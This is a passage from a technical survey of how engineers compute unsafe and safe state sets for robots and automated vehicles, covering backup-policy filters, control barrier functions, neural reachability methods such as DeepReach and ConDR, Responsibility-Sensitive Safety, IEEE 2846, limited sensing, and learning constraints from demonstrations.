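Replacing the maximum over actions with a fixed policy cannot raise the value, because *V* is the highest value any policy can achieve. The states from which that policy fails therefore include all of *U*.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, computed such a set for a small aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and steers by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from the image, a simple formula turns the estimate into a steering command, and failure means being 10 metres or more from the centreline. A flight simulator rendered the camera's view at each of about a million grid points. The set of failing states was larger than with perfect estimates and the same steering formula. The extra failures were mainly near the runway's edges, where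 the network made its worst errors when the aircraft faced away from the centreline and little of the runway was in view. The larger set is correct for this controller, but it is a conservative estimate of *U* because a better controller could avoid failure from some of those states.

The same reasoning gives a method that needs no grid. The engineer picks a *backup policy*, such as "brake fully", and a small *backup set* in which that policy keeps the robot safe forever, such as standing still in free space. To check a state, a computer simulates the backup policy from there for a fixed time. If the trajectory stays out of *F* and ends in the backup set, the state is safe. Otherwise its safety is unknown, and a cautious robot treats it as unsafe. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, applied this approach to a Segway, an industrial arm, a quadrotor and a lower-body exoskeleton,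 which has far too many variables for a grid. Simulation takes longer for more complicated machines, but the time does not grow exponentially.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparative review, gives a theorem that the rescued states form a proper safe set. This set contains the backup set and lies inside the constraint set, some policy can keep the robot in it, and it grows as the simulated time gets longer. With full braking and a simulated time of two seconds, only a car at 16 m/s or slower stops before the simulation ends. A car at 20 m/s is therefore classed as unknown even a kilometre from the wall, but a simulated time of 2.5 seconds is long enough for it to stop.

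The choice of backup policy matters as much. A car travelling at 30 m/s toward a pillar 40 metres away on open ground is too close to stop, but it can avoid the pillar if its backup policy is to swerve and then brake.

Recent work tries to reduce such losses:

- *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the sets that several backup policies produce.
- *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) uses a backward reachable set to construct a better pair of backup policy and backup set.
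- *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the set while the robot is running, by reusing pieces of earlier backup trajectories.

The error is conservative only if the simulation is accurate. If the simulated car brakes better than the real one, the error becomes optimistic. Checking the trajectory only at sampled moments also makes it slightly optimistic, and *SafeSpace* acknowledges that the set it computes this way is looser than the exact one.

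### Control barrier functions

Instead of simulating, an engineer can look for a formula that describes a safe set and prove that it does. A *control barrier function* is a smooth function *h* of the state. The candidate safe set Ω consists of the states where *h* is zero or more, and it must share no state with *F*. The function has to meet this condition at every state in Ω:

some permitted action *u* gives ∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

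where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for example α(*h*) = *h*. The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. Well inside Ω the condition lets *h* fall, but more slowly the closer *h* is to zero, and on the boundary it must not fall at all.

If the condition holds, any reasonably smooth controller that always picks an action satisfying the inequality keeps the robot in Ω forever. Yu adds, in a chapter of the textbook *Safety-Critical Control for Robots*, that such a controller also steers the robot back towards Ω if something pushes it out. The certificate covers a family of controllers, which can perform any task that the inequality allows.

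For the car, one choice is *h* = *s* − *v*²/16, which is *V* for brakes that can decelerate the car at 8 m/s². Full braking keeps *h* constant, so the condition holds everywhere in Ω. With α(*h*) = *h*, in metres per second, a car at 20 m/s may coast until it is 45 metres from the wall. At the same speed, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more when it is 35 metres away, and at the full 8 m/s² when it is 25 metres away.

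Other natural choices of *h* fail. The distance *h* = *s* changes at the rate −*v* whatever the brakes do, so a moving car close to the wall has no action that satisfies the inequality. The formula *h* = *s* − *v*²/20 assumes the car can brake at 10 m/s². If it can brake at only 8 m/s², then on the boundary at 20 m/s, *h* still falls by 4 metres per second under full braking, so the set this formula describes includes states from which the car cannot avoid hitting the wall. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) warns that an arbitrary safety function may not qualify, especially when the robot's actions have limits.

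A function that meets the condition everywhere gives a conservative estimate of *U*, while an unchecked function may include safe states or miss unsafe ones. Papers often use the name for candidates tested only at sample points, and the certificate does not apply to those.

It is hard to find a valid function for a complicated machine. Hsu and colleagues know of no general method, and the known methods work only for restricted types of system or become too slow as the number of variables grows. Many also produce small sets. For example, *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes a common construction, a region around a resting state in which simple feedback keeps the robot steady, and notes that this region may be a very small part of the constraint set. A standard way to enlarge it is to simulate a backup policy that leads into it.

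According to Hsu and colleagues, *V* is a valid control barrier function for the maximal safe set wherever it is smooth, so the barrier condition itself does not force a smaller Ω. An engineer who wants the largest possible Ω therefore still has to compute *V*.

### Neural approximations

A neural network can store an approximate *V* in a few million numbers, however many variables the state has. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, trains such a network without examples of correct values. It draws random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the continuous equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce that error.

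The violation never reaches zero everywhere, and DeepReach penalises positive and negative violations equally. Givens and colleagues compared DeepReach's output with the reference solution for the two aircraft. In the six-variable version, the output was above the true value at about half of the states, making those states look safer than they are.

Their own method, ConDR, changes the training in three ways. It writes the output as *g* minus a positive correction, so the network can never mark a failed state as safe. It penalises the dangerous direction of error from a small buffer ε onwards, so that a small remaining error still leaves the value too low. A further term stops the network from marking everything as unsafe. Givens and colleagues then used each network to take over from a simple controller whenever *V* fell to zero, and measured how often the vehicles collided. These are the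 results for starting states that nobody had confirmed as safe:

| System | No safety check | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

ConDR took control about as often as DeepReach, except on the quadrotor, where ConDR took control in 1.4% of steps and DeepReach in 0.6%. On the three-variable system, DeepReach's unsafe set had a 94% overlap with the true one, and ConDR's had 93%. But in runs against a pursuing aircraft that began from states the reference solution had confirmed as safe, DeepReach collided in 4.6% and ConDR in none, because their errors went in different directions.

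Givens and colleagues also tried the DeepReach network with a slightly positive threshold, counting every state with a value below it as unsafe. This too produced zero collisions on the three-variable system, but the network intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR, because a uniform buffer adds caution even where the network was already right.

In a test without the term that stops the network from marking everything as unsafe, the network did mark everything as unsafe, and the aircraft collided in 35% of runs, compared with 18% with no safety check at all. A probable reason is that the network was always in control and its values, though all negative, could no longer be used to tell good actions from bad ones. A conservative estimate of the unsafe set protects a robot only if the robot also has an effective action to take.

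This collapse is possible because the safety Bellman equation has more than one solution. Replacing every value above −10 in the correct *V* for the cells with −10 gives a table that still satisfies the equation at every state but marks every state as unsafe. The correct *V* is the largest solution. Starting from *g* and working downwards finds it, but a network that starts from random numbers is not guaranteed to.

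Many learning methods therefore use a *discount factor* γ slightly below 1, in a version that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019:

*V*(*x*) = (1 − γ) *g*(*x*) + γ min{ *g*(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) }

This equation has exactly one solution, but the solution is never below the true value and is often above it, so it can make a state look safer than it is. The state (3, 3) has a true value of −1. With γ = 0.9 it gets −0.61, and with γ = 0.7 it gets +0.11, which marks a doomed state as safe. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which a smaller γ makes training stable and a γ close to 1 makes the answer accurate. It avoids this trade-off by cutting the horizon into short time slices and solving each one backwards from the end, in a form that has a single solution without discounting. It also simulates the learned policy from each training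 state. No policy can beat the best one, so the simulated result is a lower bound on *V* as long as the value at the end of the simulation is accurate. The network then learns the lower of its own estimate and the simulated one.

Networks now handle far more variables than grids can, and their guarantees are of three kinds.

Some guarantees follow from the structure of the network. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* uses the same "*g* minus a correction" form as ConDR, for systems with up to 13 variables. This form keeps known obstacles outside the predicted safe set even if training goes badly. It protects against mistakes about *F* but not about the doomed states around *F*, which are the reason for computing *U*.

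Other guarantees are statistical. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained networks for systems with up to 80 variables. One test system was a quadrotor with 13 variables that has to pass through a gate. The network marked 3.7% of all states as safe. Sampling showed that, within a subset containing nearly all of these, at most 1% of states lead to failure, with a one in ten billion chance of error. No part of the sets produced by two competing methods passed this test. The 3.7% is small mainly because failure is unavoidable from most random states, for example because the quadrotor is already falling too fast. The network was still conservative, marking as unsafe about a fifth of the states from which the quadrotor succeeded.

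A failure rate of 1% is far from the one in a billion per hour that aviation demands. It is also measured on states drawn evenly from the whole set. Errors tend to cluster near the boundary, where a robot trying to move quickly spends much of its time, so it could meet bad states more than 1% of the time. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the conservatism of statistical checks. Its method computes a coarse, cautious safe set in advance, and the robot re-examines nearby excluded states as it moves. In simulated drone races, this helped the drones reach their goals safely more often.

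In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) fix a backup policy and use a program to formally prove that every state the network marks as safe is outside *F* and that the backup policy leads from there to another state marked as safe. The marked region is therefore a safe set in the exact sense, though a conservative one because it relies on a single policy. The proof is NP-hard, so the time it takes can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. To reduce this time, the method first searches for whole regions of counterexamples and retrains the network on them, which shortened the proofs and generally enlarged the certified regions. In tests with a small racing car on a real circuit, the method led to no violations of the safety constraints.

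The program proves these facts about a second neural network that approximates how the car moves under the backup policy. The proof applies to the car only if that network matches the car's motion exactly throughout the certified region. Where the network predicts slightly better braking than the real car achieves, the proof is still valid for the network, but the estimate is optimistic.

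## Uncertainty, other road users and limited sight

Whether a robot can avoid failure depends on what the designer assumes about everything the robot does not control. If *D* is the set of disturbances the designer allows for, enlarging *D* never shrinks the unsafe set *U*, because any policy that avoids failure under the larger set also avoids it under the smaller one.

In traffic, *D* includes whatever other road users may do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars. If the other drivers may do anything, no action by the middle car can rule out a crash. A car that had to avoid such positions could not drive in ordinary traffic.

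### Robust and probabilistic safety

The unsafe set as defined so far assumes *robust* safety, in which one policy keeps the system out of *F* under every sequence of disturbances from *D*. A policy is *probabilistically safe* from a starting state if, with disturbances drawn from a known distribution,

P(*x*ₖ ∉ *F* for every *k* ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Each condition has its own unsafe set, the states from which no policy satisfies it. Hsu and colleagues note that the two conditions coincide when δ = 0 and the distribution covers all of *D*.

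The main advantage of the robust form is that it needs no estimate of how often disturbances occur. If *D* includes a driver who brakes fully for no reason, the guarantee covers that driver, however rare such drivers are. The probabilistic form permits some failures even when the model is exactly right, but it can handle the many disturbances that have no sensible upper limit. A sensor's error, for example, is usually small but occasionally enormous, and a designer who had to allow for the largest conceivable error might find no safe state at all.

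The probability must also refer to a stated period. Some methods limit the chance of failure at each step instead of over the whole run. A car that makes ten decisions a second, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, has a 3.5% chance of failing within an hour. If the chance per decision never falls, the car is certain to fail eventually, so every state is unsafe over an infinite horizon for any δ below 1. Designers who use probabilities therefore often work with a finite horizon.

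A good average safety record can hide a systematic failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours. Suppose a driverless car kills somebody every time it meets a wrong-way driver at night, which happens once in ten million hours, and otherwise never has a fatal accident. On average it is ten times safer than a human driver, but it cannot handle that situation, and its record would be much worse in a town where a confusing slip road leads more drivers to go the wrong way.

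Testing may not reveal the problem either. If a car has a fatal accident once per million hours on average, a million-hour test has about a 37% chance of recording none. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a fatal accident rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers, and calculate that demonstrating this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

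The robust form also relies on statistics, because the limits of *D* are often based on probabilities. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) object in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that setting a "worst" case that is only probably the worst "simply buries the problem". For example, a braking limit of about 10 m/s² covers most cars but not all.

### Probabilistic collision states

The definition of an inevitable collision state requires knowing how the obstacles will move, and nobody knows that about pedestrians. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a probability:

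PCS(*s*) = 1 − max over the robot's action sequences of P(no collision, starting from *s*).

A state from which the robot's best manoeuvre succeeds 97% of the time has a value of 0.03. The value is 1 exactly when *s* is an inevitable collision state, so the new definition includes the old one as a special case. A designer can tell the robot to avoid states above a chosen level of risk.

A program computes the value by predicting each person's position as a probability distribution that widens with time. It tries a set of manoeuvres in which the robot brakes as hard as it can in different directions until it stops, and keeps the one with the lowest risk.

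People also react to robots. Althoff and colleagues distinguish *passive* people, who ignore the robot, from *active* people, who try to avoid it. Active people's movements depend on the robot's, and the robot's best manoeuvre depends on theirs, so neither can be worked out first. The program therefore chooses the manoeuvre as if everyone were passive, then lets each person respond with an effort between none and the maximum. Active people never raise the risk in this model because it includes no hostile people.

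The result is a lower bound on the risk, because in each time interval the calculation counts only the most dangerous person. If three people each have an independent 10% chance of colliding with the robot, the calculation gives 10%, but the chance that at least one of them collides with it is 27%. Althoff and colleagues chose the lower bound because an upper bound would break the link with inevitable collision states. A robot that relied on this bound alone would underestimate the risk in crowds, where the method is meant to be used.

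### The freezing robot

Robots that allow for too much uncertainty often stop moving. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition of this *freezing robot problem*, in which a planner decides that "all forward paths are unsafe" and the robot halts or makes needless manoeuvres.

One cause is the growing uncertainty that Fraichard described. If people stand evenly spaced at 0.55 per square metre and can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction, the areas they might occupy grow to cover the whole floor in about two-thirds of a second.

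Better prediction does not fully solve the freezing problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot that doesn't model cooperation can freeze even if it knows everyone's future path exactly. In a dense crowd, the predicted paths may leave no gap, because gaps open when people make room for someone moving forward. *Frozone* (2020) describes a robot that identifies the pedestrians likely to trap it and steers away from the area they are about to fill. The method is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre. In denser crowds, according to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely unless people help.

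Freezing also has milder forms. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* cites one experiment in which performance became three times worse as density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot stopped completely only at 0.55. An autonomous car that creeps across a junction has the same problem.

The opposite assumption, that other people will be polite, makes *U* too small. A robot that expects pedestrians to step aside will drive at a pedestrian who is looking at a phone. Some methods start with cautious assumptions and relax them after watching how a particular person behaves, but Hsu and colleagues point out that this usually loses the guarantee of safety for all time. A driver who has been gentle for ten minutes can still brake hard.

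Leung's university lecture course *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy* (2024) compares methods by what they assume other road users might do. Some guard against every possible movement, while others guard only against hard braking. Leung stresses that manufacturers, regulators and other stakeholders disagree about which assumptions are reasonable, so someone has to choose which to use.

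### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a proposal for making that choice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, developed it as a mathematical version of the legal *duty of care*, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver has to allow for reasonable mistakes by others but may ignore unreasonable ones. The model formalises five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, be careful where you cannot see, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

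The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. It then brakes until it stops. The required gap is the distance the rear car covers minus the distance the front car covers:

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*), or zero if this is negative.

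Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, *b* is the least braking it must then apply, and *B* is the hardest braking assumed for the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it reacts and is then moving at 21 m/s. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

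The value of *B* is an assumption about another driver's brakes and behaviour. The table varies only *B*, and its last column shows how many five-metre cars could use a lane if every car kept exactly the required gap.

| Hardest braking expected of the car ahead | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 3,530 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
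| It can stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

In the last row, the rear car treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because it would prevent normal traffic flow, and they argue that regulators should set such parameters.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a *proper response*. It must be braking at *b* or harder within time ρ, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The earlier traffic rule that needed a timer also allowed a short delay before braking. Each car works out its response to every other car separately and obeys the strictest limit, so the demands do not conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move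 Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof of the same result.

The states that RSS classifies as dangerous are a conservative estimate of *U*, because the rule assumes a fixed policy for the rear car. If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and does not accelerate while reacting, a gap of 10 metres is enough against a front car that brakes at 8 m/s². The remaining 30 metres of the RSS gap allow for a slower response. They can also help when an assumption fails. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, a rear car 40.4 metres behind hits it at 14 m/s when braking at 4 m/s², but stops in time when braking at 8 m/s².

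### Criticisms of the model

RSS guarantees that a car following its rules will not cause an accident, but not that it will never be in one. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car has a green light and a pedestrian is waiting at the crossing. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car will hit them even though it has followed the rules. RSS in effect removes from the failure set any collisions that are someone else's fault under its rules. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) distinguishes between causing an accident and having one, and adds that when cars perceive each other with a delay, two cars can reach different results about when a situation became dangerous.

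The reply is that no car can keep the stronger promise, as the car in the middle lane shows, and that the fifth rule still requires a car to avoid other people's accidents when it can. This answers the objection only for cases where the car could not have avoided the collision at a reasonable speed. A town could decide that a reasonable speed means slowing down near every crossing, even on green. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

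Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded, found a flaw in the formula and supplied a corrected version. The original formula compares the places where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision before then. With the earlier numbers, suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4. The original formula gives a required gap of zero, because the rear car stops sooner. But the rear car is still going faster than the front car when it begins to brake, and it needs a gap of 1.9 metres to avoid a collision. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so the theorem was correct but did not cover this case.

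Their larger worry is that nobody knows the right braking values, which depend on tyres, slope, curvature and the exact strip of road under each wheel. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculate a gap of about 40 metres when both have good grip, but 695 metres when the rear car is on ice and the front car is not. A gap long enough for every condition would be too long to be useful in good weather.

Events can also violate the assumptions. A boulder may fall in front of the leading car and stop it faster than any brakes could. Koopman and colleagues cite an accident in which a lorry spilled a load of slime eels. In their most elaborate example, a car sliding down one side of an icy valley meets the car ahead sliding backwards down the other side.

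### IEEE 2846

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE issued IEEE 2846, a standard on what automated vehicles should assume about other road users. According to an IEEE presentation (2022), models must consider *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour, which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

For each common situation it covers, the standard lists the quantities that need a limit. A car following another must assume a maximum braking rate for the car ahead, and a car passing a cyclist must assume a maximum sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time for the cyclist. The presentation gives these limits as symbols, so a developer still has to choose the numbers. It reports only two precedents in regulation. Germany lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule for automated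 lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency.

IEEE later published a guide, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to choose values, update them as a situation develops and check them (IEEE, 2024). According to IEEE's working-group page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. It is therefore best understood as a checklist for *D*. Two manufacturers can both follow it and still compute different unsafe sets, but a regulator can ask each for the same list of numbers and compare them.

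### What the robot knows

So far we have assumed that the robot knows its state exactly. Real sensors have errors, and walls and lorries block their view. Hsu and colleagues therefore replace the state with an *information state*, which summarises everything the robot has observed. In the robust version, it is the set of all states consistent with those observations.

An information state has failed if any state it contains is in *F*, so a robot that cannot rule out a collision counts as having had one. An information state is safe if a single policy, using only what the robot observes, avoids failure from every state it contains. Suppose a car at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop before a wall, and its sensor is accurate to within 2 metres. A reading of 28 metres is safe because the true distance is at least 26. A reading of 26 metres is unsafe because the true distance could be 24, even if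 the car is actually 26 metres away and could stop.

Two cars can therefore be in the same true state while only one of them is safe. Because safety depends on what the robot knows, better sensors can make a car safe without changing its position, speed or brakes. But the guarantee holds only if the true state is in the set of states the robot considers possible. If the software does not detect a wall, the car can meet the definition of safe until it hits the wall.

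Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot in a place where nothing else moves stays safe if it never takes an action that would prevent it from stopping within the space it already knows to be empty. Under this rule, a car in fog with 30 metres of visibility, brakes of 8 m/s² and a half-second delay may drive at up to 18.3 m/s. If something could come out of the fog at 10 m/s, the limit falls to 10.4 m/s. Even then, the limit guarantees only that the car will have stopped before the object reaches it, which is the passive motion safety that Fraichard proposed.

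Hidden people raise the same dilemma as visible ones. A child may be standing behind any parked van. If the child is 2 metres from the car's path and walks out at 1.8 m/s, a car with the same brakes and delay can stop in time only if it is driving at 4.9 m/s or less. This limit depends heavily on the child's speed. Studies listed in IEEE's presentation recorded jaywalkers at up to 4.6 m/s, and running ones at up to 12.4 m/s. At 4.6 m/s the child reaches the car's path before the car has begun to brake, so the car cannot stop in time at any driving speed.

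Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a maximum speed for any hidden person or vehicle, so that a car may pass a row of parked vehicles at a moderate speed. Koopman and colleagues would let the assumption depend on context. They write that treating every parked car as hiding a child about to run out would cause "gridlock 24 hours a day", but a ball rolling into the street should slow the car to a crawl. Their approach seems better, as long as the car recognises cues like the ball.

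Limited sight can also lead to an accident for which RSS holds no one responsible. For example, a car may be following another at a proper distance when the leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the follower hits it. The follower is not responsible because it was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping its own safe distance, and the leader is not responsible because it was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this, and prove that such accidents cannot happen if everyone follows the rules.

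### Losing sight of an obstacle

A robot may lose sight of an obstacle because another object blocks the view or the vision software fails. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, 2020) computes the states from which a car can still avoid a collision if it loses sight of the obstacle at any moment and never sees it again.

The method first computes every position the obstacle could reach from where the car last saw it, a region that grows with time. It then uses reachability analysis to find the states from which the car can stay out of this region. These states form the *eyes-closed safety kernel*. The car may drive normally inside the kernel, but switches to the precomputed avoidance manoeuvre if it reaches the edge or loses sight of the obstacle.

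Suppose a cat is 5 metres from a car's path and can run at 3 m/s. If the car will pass the spot where the cat could cross in 1.5 seconds, it can continue without looking, because the cat can cover only 4.5 metres in that time. If the car will take 2 seconds, it has to keep watching, because the cat could cover 6 metres. It may continue while it can see that the cat is staying put, but it must always have enough room to stop or turn away without further information.

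Laine and colleagues worked through an example in which a car has a top speed of 4 units and an obstacle has a top speed of 3. Apart from states already in collision, the unsafe states were those in which the car was heading towards the obstacle and could not turn away in time. The car could escape from every other state because it was faster. It could even start at a position the obstacle could reach within five seconds, since it could leave before the obstacle arrived.

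The kernel is strictly smaller than the safe set of a car that never loses sight of the obstacle, because some escapes work only if the car can see which way the obstacle goes. The guarantee also requires the car to detect immediately that it has lost sight of the obstacle, which Laine and colleagues acknowledge is a hard problem in itself. The car cannot do this if its vision software wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence.

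Planning as if hidden areas will stay hidden is also cautious. Hsu and colleagues describe later work by Zhang and Fisac, in which the robot accounts for what it will be able to see from its future positions. A car approaching a blind corner can then move outwards to see round it earlier, and its safety check tests whether it will detect a hidden vehicle before a collision becomes unavoidable.

### Declaring the assumptions

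All these assumptions should be declared in the operational design domain. Hsu and colleagues extend it beyond roads and weather to the behaviour of nearby people and the limits of the sensors.

A sceptic could object that guarantees based on assumptions about other drivers are empty. A manufacturer could assume that no car ahead ever brakes harder than 4 m/s², keep a gap of 15.4 metres and call the result provably safe. The proof would be valid, but the vehicle could still hit a car that braked harder than assumed.

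The objection is right that a proof does not show that its assumptions are true. But if failure is impossible while the assumptions hold, the probability of failure is at most the probability that at least one of them is violated. The probability of a violation is often easier to measure. Recordings of ordinary traffic are enough to estimate how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², whereas measuring a new car's crash rate requires driving it for millions of hours. After an accident, investigators can also check whether each declared assumption held. The guarantee is empty only if its assumptions are undeclared or cannot be checked.

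*Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024) notes that worst-case assumptions make vehicles systematically underperform, and that methods which adapt to the situation still depend on uncertain perception. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain into many small ones, such as dry flat motorway at about 55 mph, or a hill with patches of ice. Engineers would prove safety separately in each, and the car would estimate which one it is in. Koopman and colleagues admit that this can look like "shuffling uncertainty around", since the car may choose the wrong one. But the car could keep short following distances on a dry motorway, because those distances would no longer have to be safe on an icy hill.

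A car can lose its safe distance by moving from one domain to another. At 20 m/s on a dry road, 40.4 metres behind another car is a safe distance. If the following car reaches ice that cuts its braking to 1 m/s² while the car ahead still has grip, the required gap rises to about 206 metres. Even if the car recognises the ice immediately, it is already too close. Koopman and colleagues therefore want the car to adjust early, for example by slowing down before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing, whether or not it has detected ice.

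## Learning the two sets from demonstrations, images and language

An engineer can use signed distance as the margin function for hitting a pillar, but not for spilling sweets from an open bag. Writing a margin function for the spill would require the position of every sweet and the shape of the bag, and computing the unsafe set would also require a model of how the bag folds when a gripper pulls on it. Dishes toppling out of a cupboard and coffee overflowing raise the same difficulty. Yet anyone looking at the table can tell whether the sweets have spilled, so researchers have tried to learn the two sets from recordings of people avoiding the failure, from labelled images, and from a picture or sentence describing what the robot must avoid.

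### Learning from safe demonstrations

*Inverse constraint learning* uses recordings of an expert performing tasks without failing, together with the reward for each task, to infer what the expert was avoiding. It looks for states that someone who cared only about the reward would visit but the expert does not. For example, if the shortest route through a wood is straight ahead but every driver goes around one spot on it, there is probably a tree there.

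Researchers usually hoped to recover the failure set *F* this way, in this case the positions of the trees. Qadri and colleagues showed that the method recovers the unsafe set *U* instead. They start from the earlier result that a robot's best policies are the same whether it must avoid *U* or only *F*, because a policy that always avoids one set also avoids the other. Safe demonstrations alone therefore cannot show which set the expert was trying to avoid.

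Their theorem covers one round of an idealised version of the method. The method first trains a learner on the reward with no constraint. It then trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's, and the best possible classifier gives each state the score

*c*(*x*) = log( ρ_L(*x*) / ρ_E(*x*) ),

where ρ_L and ρ_E are the shares of time that the learner and the expert spend in state *x*. If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert 1%, the score is about 0.7. If the expert spends only 0.001% there, the score is 7.6, and if the expert never goes there, it is infinite. The method marks the states with an infinite score as forbidden. The expert never enters *U* and, by assumption, visits every state outside it at least occasionally, so the forbidden states are exactly *U*.

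That assumption is hard to meet. In the theorem, the expert gets a bonus for varied behaviour, which spreads the demonstrations over every safe state. In the example of the car and the wall, the expert would sometimes have to approach at 20 m/s until 25.1 metres away and then brake fully. Human drivers don't do this. If they always leave 10 metres to spare, the learned set includes those 10 metres, so it is a conservative estimate of *U*. Demonstrations of many tasks reduce the problem, because different starts and goals lead through different states. The theorem also assumes that the learner and the classifier are both optimal, which no real training run achieves.

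Qadri and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated *Dubins car*, a simple model whose state is a position and a heading. The car had to drive round a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could drive at speeds from −0.9 (reversing) to 2.1. A less agile version could drive at speeds from −0.1 to 1.3 and had less than half the turning rate. Disturbances pushed either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. For each car, the researchers gave the method about 200 expert demonstrations, each with its own start and goal. They then compared the learned sets with the true unsafe sets, which they computed on a grid of 200 points per variable.

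Disturbances along both axes can together push a car at about 0.85. The agile car can reverse slightly faster than that, so it can back away from the obstacle, and its unsafe set is hardly larger than the obstacle. The less agile car cannot reverse that fast, so its unsafe set extends well beyond the obstacle. The learned set was also larger for the less agile car, and both learned sets resembled the true unsafe sets. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to states that the demonstrations rarely covered. They also think the result explains why the difference between *U* and *F* had gone unnoticed, since earlier work often used agile robots, for which the two sets nearly coincide.

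The result lets an engineer with enough safe demonstrations estimate *U* without writing down *F* or solving the safety Bellman equation.

### Reusing a learned set on another robot

*U* depends on the dynamics, so a constraint learned from demonstrations does too. Transferring the constraint from a less agile robot to a more agile one makes the second robot too cautious, as in the earlier example of the van and the car that brakes twice as hard.

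In the opposite direction, from cars to van, the outcome depends on how the engineer uses the set. At 20 m/s, the set learned from the cars reaches 25 metres from the wall. If the engineer treats it as the van's unsafe set, the van starts to brake 25 metres away and hits the wall at 14 m/s. If the engineer treats it as a failure set and uses the van's braking ability to compute which states lead to it, the resulting set reaches 50 metres, which is exactly the van's stopping distance.

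Qadri and colleagues say that transfer from a moderately agile robot, such as a car, to a less agile one, such as a van, also gives an over-cautious result. This seems to be a mistake, because they also assume that the less agile robot's unsafe set contains the other's. From any state outside its own unsafe set, the van has a policy that stays outside that set forever. The same policy also avoids the car's unsafe set, so reusing the car's set doesn't rule out anything the van could safely do. Excess caution can arise when neither set contains the other, for example if one robot brakes hard and the other swerves quickly.

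An engineer who wants *F* itself needs more varied demonstrations. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one set from each of several robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the sets share. With the car and the van, this leaves the car's set, which still includes being 10 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. The shared states equal *F* only if, from every state outside *F*, at least one robot could have avoided entering *F*.

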